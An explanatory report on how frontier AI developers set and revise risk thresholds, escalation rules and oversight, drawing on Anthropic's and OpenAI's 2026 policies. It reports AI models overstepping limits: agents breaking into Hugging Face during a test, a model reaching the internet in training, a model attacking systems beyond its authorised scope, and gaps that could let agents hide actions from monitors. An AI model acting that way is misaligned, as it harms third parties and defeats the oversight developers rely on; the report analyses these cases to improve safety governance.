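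The last row describes the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

These promises cannot amount to a fixed tolerance. If Anthropic finishes a model that would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and its nearest rival is a year behind, Anthropic must hold the model back. If the rival catches up the following month, Anthropic may release the model, even though it is just as dangerous.

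Anthropic added other obligations in the same rewrite. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, estimating the risk that remains after its safeguards and explaining whether the benefits justify it. It must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small beside that of rivals' models. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its progress, although it describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. Outsiders therefore learn more about the risk Anthropic accepts, even though the company has weakened its promises about how large that risk can be.

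The rewrite replaced the old policy two weeks after Anthropic announced, on 10 February, that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on judgements that were "more subjective than we would like".

### From helping experts to replacing them

Anthropic next changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon from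 start to finish without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise need. The weapon must also be able to cause an event at least as bad as Covid-19.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". An invented example shows what the company may have had in mind. Suppose five hostile groups have a leading specialist, 100 well-funded hostile groups do not, and each group attempts one attack. A model that helps the specialists, doubling their groups' chance of success from 10% to 20%, adds 0.5 expected successful attacks. A model that can replace a specialist, raising the other 100 groups' chance from zero to 10%, adds 10. In this example, replacing experts adds 20 times as much expected harm as helping them, so a company with limited resources has good reason to concentrate on the risk of replacement.

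However, an extra 0.5 attacks would still far exceed any tolerance discussed so far. A developer with a fixed tolerance would have to count the help its model gives to experts as well as the work it does in their place. Moving the capability threshold is harmless only if the developer has another way to keep the smaller risk within its tolerance.

The change soon affected how Anthropic assessed a model. On 9 June, two weeks after the change took effect, Anthropic published the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the novel weapons threshold. Significant uplift to such actors is close to what the old threshold described. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its August Risk Report, that its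 models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers without meeting the new wording.

Crossing the threshold would not have forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would have had to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, such as further areas of biology, and share with policymakers its analysis of the most worrying routes to a weapon. Wider filters have a commercial cost because they also block some biologists doing legitimate work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards on one public model during the year.

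A well-chosen threshold also achieves little if the safeguards behind it are switched off. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its rating of the risk from known weapons as a result, though the rating was still no higher than "low". A control indicator that measured only how often the filters stopped forbidden requests would have missed the gap, because it would have excluded conversations that bypassed the filters. The company also needed to measure the share of all conversations that went through the filters.

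### Twice the rate of progress

Anthropic has had even more trouble defining its threshold for automated research. AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, perhaps before the company can build safeguards. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI has caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress.

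Anthropic has defined that acceleration in three ways since February. In version 3.0, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double that rate, because they may still have to wait for the same computers. In Anthropic's example, a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold gain, which a company that doubled its rate of progress would achieve in one year.

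In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research while other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. To meet the threshold, progress now has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it has observed without such help.

Suppose a company measures its models on an index. Before AI began to help, the fastest they improved was 10 points a year. Easy improvements have since run out, so they would now improve by only 6 points a year without AI, but with AI they improve by 12. AI has doubled the current rate of progress, but 12 points a year is only a fifth faster than the old record. The company would have to reach 20 points a year to meet the July definition.

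Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of a runaway process. If other sources of progress keep slowing as fast as AI speeds research up, the trend may continue unchanged. This reasoning is sensible, but it addresses only one danger. AI that does half of a company's research also makes that research harder for people to understand and check, whatever the overall pace. Anthropic's recommendations for this threshold include guarding against AI systems that manipulate the evidence about their safety. That danger depends on how much of the work the systems do, and it could become serious in the company with 12 points a year.

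Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and the August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) highlights the report's account of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". It said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, and that its models had saturated its clearest tests. METR, an independent evaluator that read the unredacted report, used Anthropic's own figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just under double.

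Anthropic then changed its assessment within a few weeks. In its share prospectus of 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it said it might soon meet the threshold and was considering changes to its policy (UA.News, *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch). In a second amendment on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) compares the three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and finds that Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

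It makes sense to count expected acceleration, because a developer can measure acceleration only after the faster research has produced better models, and by then it may be too late to prepare. However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test results. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

The consequences of meeting the threshold are also unclear. Anthropic has to work towards an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records all critical work on AI development and uses AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and by its own models. It also has to run ambitious security projects and examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. Its internal testers have to become better at defeating its safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programmes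 combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed a goal of this kind for its biological weapons filters on 6 October, almost three months early.

Other obligations apply only once a model is "highly capable", meaning that Anthropic has concluded that it crossed the threshold. They include the promises to delay and a mandatory outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the second amendment, says that Anthropic didn't think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has met the threshold as a company but doesn't yet have a highly capable model. This argument is possible because the threshold measures a rate of progress across several models, whereas the obligations apply to individual ones. The promises to delay also cover models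 that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, but the definition that triggers outside review doesn't include them.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had not planned a delay among its measures for this threshold.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

At about the same time, in early August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached Critical, the highest cybersecurity threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*, and paused some work on the model. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Another of its unreleased models had by then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered the framework,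 most of which dated from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building.

The break-in exposed a weakness in any rule that ties safeguards to capability. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A developer that protects only the models it believes to be dangerous will leave a dangerous model unprotected if it underestimates that model's abilities. It could reduce this risk by applying some safeguards to every model above a low level of ability, well before tests suggest a need for them.

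OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. The monitor examines every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. The 30-minute target is a key control indicator that an auditor could check, but a fast alert is useful only if the monitor detects the worrying activity and someone can stop it in time.

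In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

Reaching OpenAI's highest threshold therefore led to restrictions and extra safeguards, but did not prevent the model's release. That could be consistent with a very low tolerance if the restrictions are effective enough. Suppose the unrestricted model would add 10 major cyberattacks a year. Restrictions that prevent 90% of them would leave one a year, and restrictions that prevent 99.9% would leave one a century. OpenAI has not said whether it would accept either rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards match its tolerance.

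Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. For example, a model told to look for flaws in one computer might go on to attack others. None of the three hazards in OpenAI's 2025 framework directly covers this behaviour. If the report is right, OpenAI held Astra back over a problem for which it had no threshold, even though it had released an earlier model that crossed its highest threshold.

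The two decisions are compatible, because a restriction on hacking requests works only if the model obeys it. They also show that good judgement can make up for an incomplete list of thresholds. But no public commitment required OpenAI to shelve the model, so it could decide differently next time.

### Learning from evidence or yielding to pressure

Companies that revise a threshold nearly always say they have learned something, while critics often reply that the company changed it because a model was about to cross it. Both can be true. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the deadline to six months. It said that frequent deadlines had forced its teams to rush tests instead of improving them. This explanation is plausible, but a company that just found the deadline inconvenient would have made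 the same change.

The dropped pledge divided observers in a similar way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, treats the change as a matter of trust and considers whether Anthropic broke its promises and whether it had benefited from people who relied on them.

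Looking at the details of each policy revision is more useful than listing a company's good and bad deeds, because such lists don't settle its motives. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, listed the new policy among several disappointing decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly choices the company had made for safety, including aggressive biology filters and the delay of an earlier Mythos model, and observed that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each of them.

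A company that changes a threshold before it knows how its next model will perform can't be tailoring the threshold to the result. When Anthropic revised its novel weapons threshold, two weeks before it published its findings on Mythos 5, it had almost certainly trained the model and may have tested it. Under the rule suggested earlier, which lets a company loosen a threshold only for models it has not yet trained, Anthropic would have had to judge Mythos 5 by the old wording.

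A company that changes a threshold because it has learned something should also be able to say what it learned. Anthropic met this standard in July, when it described a specific case that its research threshold had handled badly and explained how the new wording dealt with it. In May, it said that its new weapons threshold would better track the danger, a reason general enough to support almost any change. A stronger explanation would have included the evidence that helping experts was less dangerous than the company had thought.

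The direction of the changes is weaker evidence. If the early thresholds contained honest mistakes, some corrections should make them stricter. Some of Anthropic's changes did, such as the thresholds it added for automated research in 2024 and for weapons programmes run by moderately resourced states in 2025. But a cautious company might set its first thresholds too low on purpose and relax them as it learned more. Anthropic gave roughly this explanation in 2024, when it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. A series of relaxations is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the company gave in to pressure.

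Anthropic's decision in November is the best evidence that it is willing to apply a threshold against its own interests. It had made the research threshold harder to meet in July, but four months later, just before its shares began trading, it told investors that the threshold had been met. A company that wanted only to avoid the threshold could have waited for more data. But the admission would have had more serious consequences for Anthropic under the old policy, which might have required it to stop. A company can give in to pressure by weakening the consequences of a threshold without changing the threshold, so critics who compare only the wording of thresholds can miss the more important change.

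By these tests, the July revision looks mostly like learning, and the May revision looks more like a response to pressure, although Anthropic published the finding that made the change look suspicious. Anthropic justified dropping the pledge mainly by what competitors might do, and did not claim that its models had turned out to be safer. It may have been right about the competitors, but it was responding to pressure rather than to evidence about the danger.

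After revising a threshold, a developer could make these cases much easier to judge by applying both the old and new wording to the first few models it assesses and publishing both results. If the results match, the revision made no difference for those models. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the developer should have to explain why the risk it had planned to guard against no longer needs the same protection. Anthropic could have done this for Mythos 5 with little extra work, since it had already tested how much the model helped attackers.

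## Escalation: who is told, who decides and how fast

A threshold is useless if the people who could act on it learn too late that it has been crossed, or don't know that the decision is theirs. An escalation procedure names in advance who must act, and how soon, when an indicator reaches a given value. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show why this matters. In July, the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, and in September another of its models reached the internet during training.

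### The parts of an escalation rule

The table below applies a full escalation rule to the catastrophic harm row of the imaginary developer's risk appetite statement. The deadlines are invented.

| Part of the rule | For the catastrophic harm row |
|---|---|
| Warning level | Estimated risk of 1 in 50,000 a year, against a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
| Named recipient | Chief risk officer |
| Deadline | One day to report the result, then three days to decide |
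| Default action | The training run pauses if nobody decides in time |
| Record | The time of each report and decision, with the reasons |
| Condition for resuming | People outside the research team estimate that the risk is back below the limit |

The default action matters most because, without one, a training run continues if a manager can't decide whether to stop it. The developer should also write down the condition for resuming in advance, since the pressure to restart grows with every idle day.

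The Financial Stability Board's principles for banks include a breach procedure that covers some of these parts. The head of a business line that exceeds its limit promptly tells the chief risk officer and senior management. The chief risk officer monitors the limits independently and must tell the board and the chief executive about any material breach that could push the whole bank past its risk appetite. The chief executive needs a policy for notifying the board and the bank's supervisor of serious breaches, and the board checks that managers respond properly. Managers must also act on risks that are close to a limit.

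The principles use the terms "promptly" and "in a timely manner" but specify no deadlines in hours and no default action. That may be reasonable for banks, which differ widely and have supervisors who can ask questions. An AI developer needs to be more specific, because an agent that is attacking a hospital's computers can do a lot of damage while managers discuss how quickly they have to act.

Suppose the imaginary developer is training a new model and estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 a year. On Monday morning, a surprisingly high score on a biology test raises the estimate to 1 in 40,000, past the warning level. The head of research has until Tuesday morning to tell the chief risk officer, who has until Friday morning to pause the run or let it continue with closer testing. If the chief risk officer hasn't decided by then, the run pauses. If a later test raises the estimate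 to 1 in 8,000, which exceeds the developer's limit, the run stops at once, and the chief risk officer tells the chief executive and the board the same day. The chief executive's policy covers whom to tell outside the company, and the law may also set deadlines for telling them.

This exercise shows a flaw in the invented statement. It makes the chief risk officer the owner of the row, so the same person would be responsible for keeping the risk down and for reporting any failure to do so. Under the banking procedure, one person runs the activity and another monitors it. The developer should therefore make the head of research the owner and have the chief risk officer monitor the risk.

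### How early the warning has to come

A warning level has to be far enough below the limit to leave time for a response. Suppose a developer has a rule that its model may not score more than 60% on a hacking test until stronger safeguards are in place. Scores are rising by 5 points a month, and the safeguards take three months to build. Scores will rise by 15 points in that time, so the warning level can be no higher than 45%. If the warning level were 55%, scores would reach the limit one month after the warning, and the developer would then have to stop for two months or break its rule.

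Building the safeguards is only part of the delay. If the developer tests its models every two months, a score may have passed the warning level almost two months before anyone sees it. If managers then take a month to agree on a response, the total delay is six months, and the warning level has to be 30 points below the limit, at 30%. If scores rise by 8 points a month instead of 5, it has to be 48 points below, at 12%.

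Progress may also come in jumps. On Cybench, the set of hacking exercises described earlier, scores rose from 12.5% to 55% in 17 months, an average of 2.5 points a month. But each new model is a separate step, and one might score 20 points more than the last. It could cross the warning level and the limit on the same day. Testing during training gives the developer a chance to catch the model between the two.

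The catastrophic harm row needs a different calculation because risk may multiply instead of rising by a fixed amount. If the risk doubled every four months and safeguards took a year to build, it would rise eightfold before they were ready. The warning level would then have to be an eighth of the limit, or 1 in 80,000, but the invented statement sets it at 1 in 50,000. The board also intended the gap between the warning level and the limit to allow for errors in the estimate. To allow for both a fivefold error and a year's delay, the warning level would have to be 1 in 400,000.

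*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that risks are now emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their models. A developer that plans to have its safeguards ready by the release date may therefore need them months sooner.

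Nearly every new model will set off an early warning, and people stop taking a constant alarm seriously. The developer can avoid this by attaching minor consequences to the early warning and major ones to the limit. If a model scored 30% on the hacking test, the developer might start building safeguards and test every two weeks. It would stop training only if the score approached 60% before the safeguards were ready.

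### Who can stop work, and who can only advise

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The *Preparedness Framework* remains in use alongside the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in 2026 to meet new laws.

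The advisory group's leaders serve one-year terms, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI wanted to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Short terms may also make the leaders less willing to oppose managers they will soon work for again.

The Safety and Security Committee has more power. It has four members, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an Associated Press story in The Independent, the committee can halt a release it finds unsafe. Kolter described this as an ability to "request delays" until the company has put certain protections in place. He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever used this power, so outsiders can't tell how willing it is to overrule management. The committee became more independent in 2024, when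 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it. However, the power to halt a release comes too late for incidents like those of July and September 2026, which both happened while OpenAI was training or testing its models.

Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and the trust could object, but the policy didn't require their consent. The trust's main power is to choose some of the company's directors, which can change how Anthropic behaves over several years but can't stop a training run at short notice.

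Google DeepMind relies on councils. Its February 2025 framework gave three examples of bodies that might review and approve the company's plan for a model that had reached a threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. These councils could withhold approval as well as advise, but the framework did not specify which of them would make the final decision.

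These boards, committees and councils can decide whether to train or release a model, but they cannot meet within minutes of an alert. A developer also needs someone on duty with the authority to pause a run without prior approval and explain the decision afterwards.

### Keeping the alarm separate from research

A company judges its head of research largely by the models their team produces. If that person also decides whether a warning is serious, they have a reason to find that it isn't. The Financial Stability Board addresses this problem by giving the chief risk officer an independent duty to monitor limits and forbidding the heads of business lines to interfere.

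Leading AI developers have not always separated oversight from scientific leadership. In 2024, Anthropic appointed its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as its responsible scaling officer. Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, led its AGI Safety Council in 2025. Both understand the technology far better than most risk managers would, but each was overseeing work he also helped lead as a scientist.

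The main argument against independence is that an outsider may lack the expertise to tell whether a strange result shows a dangerous ability or a broken test. Researchers may also stop sharing their doubts with someone who can halt their work, and a risk officer who takes the blame for disasters but gets no credit for progress may pause work too often.

A developer can reduce these problems by making it easier to pause work than to restart it. Anyone on the research, safety or security teams could pause a run, and researchers would help explain what happened, but only the risk officer could allow it to resume. The rule is stricter for restarts because restarting by mistake could let an attack continue, while an unnecessary pause might waste a few hours of computing. The board could review the record of false alarms to judge whether the risk officer was too cautious.

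Internal audit checks whether the escalation procedure works. In a bank, auditors examine whether staff identified, escalated and reported breaches properly, and they report to the board as well as to senior management. Auditors at an AI developer can do this work without knowing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They can pick 20 alerts and compare when the system raised each one, when someone read it and when someone decided what to do. They can also set off an unannounced test alarm. Checks like these might have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters sooner.

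Pay can discourage staff from escalating problems. If researchers get a bonus for finishing a model by June, a report that delays it until August costs them the bonus. The Financial Stability Board wants banks to build their risk appetite into their pay schemes. A developer could do the same by not cutting bonuses when an honest report delays a model.

### What OpenAI noticed in July

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and coverage in Fortune, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them the same day.

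OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time, so no indicator could have crossed a warning level, and even a good list of whom to tell and by when would not have helped.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, Business Today reports, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Had that alert come during the incident, staff could have taken another 30 minutes to pause the agents and still prevented the breach with more than 29 hours to spare.

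The replay supports OpenAI's claim that monitoring would have given it time to act, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test was easy because the company already knew about this attack when it expanded the system. A replay also can't show how quickly people would have reacted to one alert among many on Saturday 11 July. Another group of agents might need much less than 30 hours to do serious harm.

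OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company did after the discovery. OpenAI immediately paused research use of its most capable models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. That run restarted on 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) notes that the stricter security requirements brought significant costs and delays to research.

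The same announcement added an escalation rule that builds on OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts. If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule has a recipient, a deadline and a default that favours stopping. Its weakness is that people still have to carry out the default. Someone may be asleep, or the research team may be sure an alert is false while the security team is not. The rule would be stronger if work could continue only when all three teams agreed, and if the pause began automatically at the deadline.

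OpenAI proposed something closer to this six weeks later. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's training guidelines recommend a priority alert to a person on call and an automatic pause of the affected run before it leads to harm. They also recommend storing records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, which would let auditors trust them. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside or outside the company.

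Employees may notice problems that monitoring misses. Axios reported that on 16 September OpenAI introduced a process for staff to report suspected incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Senior safety and alignment leaders receive these reports and decide whether to investigate further, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

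The process also sets deadlines for telling the public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays the Axios story, reports a deadline of six business days for cases ready to disclose and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably be a complex case, which would leave the most serious incidents with the loosest deadline. The process should still be an improvement, since the oldest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed that day had happened in October 2025, eleven months earlier.

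### September's alert and the 11-day pause

On Sunday 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the live internet while OpenAI was training it. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to OpenAI's account in Business Today. The team could therefore investigate during the run. After the July attack ended, OpenAI took a week to connect it with its own agents.

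The decision that followed was also broader than the incident. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. Stopping more than the run that set off the alarm makes sense if other runs might share the same weakness.

During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of its research systems, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as concluding that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort, and OpenAI itself judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Training resumed on 1 October, and the public learned of this three weeks later,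 on 23 October.

The day before that announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A weakness of this kind could make the 15-minute figure irrelevant by preventing an alert from being raised.

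OpenAI's handling of another model is a better example of how to resume work. During a limited trial inside the company, the model took actions that users hadn't authorised. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI halted access, studied the failures, turned them into new tests and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring restricted access. Tests based on the original failures give a company a clear condition for resuming, because they show whether the model repeats the behaviour, but they are less useful against failures that nobody has seen yet.

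### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model can produce no further output for a job at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop it. If Control Room fails, all requests to the models it covers are refused. This default stops work without anyone needing to be awake, but it also means that one fault could halt research across the company.

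All the figures in the table below come from OpenAI, but they are different kinds of evidence.

| What OpenAI timed | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| July attack: from the agents' escape to an alert | About 30 minutes | Later replay |
| August rule: from a concern surfacing to an alert | 30 minutes | Target |
| August rule: from an alert to a pause, unless staff clear it | 30 minutes | Instruction to staff |
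| September incident: from the breach to an alert | Within 15 minutes | Account of a real event |
| September incident: from the alert to a human review | 3 minutes | Account of a real event |
| Control Room: from a stop instruction to no further output | At most 35 seconds | Stated maximum |

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only after a person or an automated monitor has decided to stop the job. It adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures for how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

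The August rule allows an hour to pass before OpenAI's staff give the instruction. If they used the full hour, cutting the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI is trying to do, would shorten the whole response by only about 1%. An automatic pause at the moment of the alert would cut the response roughly in half, but it would also interrupt more harmless research. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how much more without knowing how many of its alerts are false.

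### Reviews before a model moves on

Besides raising an alarm when something has gone wrong, a company can require approval before work moves to a more dangerous stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages. A model begins in research, where OpenAI trains and tests it in isolated environments. It then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and then to external deployment, where other people and organisations can use it. The model needs a safety review before it advances to each new stage.

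The advantage of such a review is that the model stays where it is until someone makes a decision. During a training run, the work continues while people are undecided, unless the company has set a different default. OpenAI also confirmed in the post that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow down releases.

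A review between stages wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were still in the research stage. OpenAI's September guidelines address this gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

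The November post is vague about who makes the final decision. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, but doesn't specify which ones must be. It also says reviewers consider whether a model's combined protections are "sufficient" for its abilities and access. Because it sets no level of risk above which they would be insufficient, two reviewers could follow the procedure and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

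## Laws and outside checks on developers' tolerances

The OpenAI reviewers who decide whether a model's protections are sufficient work for a company that will earn money from the model. The company would bear only part of the cost of a disaster, which can make it too lenient. In an invented example, a developer could earn an extra $700 million by releasing a model early, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, more than the developer would gain. But the developer is worth $500 billion and can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, which leaves it with an expected gain of at least $200 million.

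In such a case, an early release is still worth the risk by this measure if customers would gain $400 million more from it than they pay, which would bring the total benefit to $1.1 billion. The developer's accounts leave out both the customers' gain and the half of the damage that the developer could never pay for, so they are a poor guide to how much risk the public should bear.

### Who should choose the level

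Anyone who sets a tolerance for catastrophe has to decide how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when nobody knows the risk. Koessler and colleagues list these questions among the reasons it is hard to agree on a threshold. A company has no special authority to answer them, which is the main reason to prefer that a regulator set the tolerance. A regulator can also consult the public first, as America's nuclear regulator did in the 1980s.

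In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) compare AI with food and medicine, where governments don't let manufacturers be the only judges of whether their products are safe. Google, by contrast, itself decided how to define its threshold for hacking ability, whether its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had crossed it and what to do next. Newman and colleagues don't regard industry associations as independent judges either, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. They want governments, universities and civil society groups to help choose the thresholds as well as check them.

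Koessler and colleagues partly accept the usual objection that regulators don't know enough. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about how many hostile groups exist, how competent they are and where society is vulnerable, so neither can estimate the risk alone. In the hypothetical chain of steps towards a deadly attack, the company could better estimate how much a model helps an attacker learn what to do, and the government could better estimate how often attackers get caught.

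This objection applies to leaving the risk estimate to regulators, but not to letting them set the tolerance. A legislature doesn't need to understand how a model works to decide that a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of 1,000 deaths is too high. It does need experts to check whether a company has stayed below that level. Koessler and colleagues warn that this would take a lot of effort, and that regulators might have to produce their own estimates. But because a tolerance doesn't tell companies which safeguards to use, they could adopt better or cheaper ones without waiting for the law to change.

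### What the European Code requires

The European Union comes closest to making companies state what risk they will accept. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, turns the Code's safety and security chapter into a procedure.

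The developer always assesses four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other risks from its models. For each risk it defines tiers, which are levels of model ability with safeguards attached, and at least one tier must be beyond what its current models can do. It then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. If either is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again before going ahead. It repeats the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable model on the market, with a few exceptions.

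A model reaches METR's sample tier for cyberattacks when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing it, and it must check the identity of customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities before releasing it. A developer that feared its tests might miss half of a model's ability could leave a safety margin by acting at four hours instead of eight.

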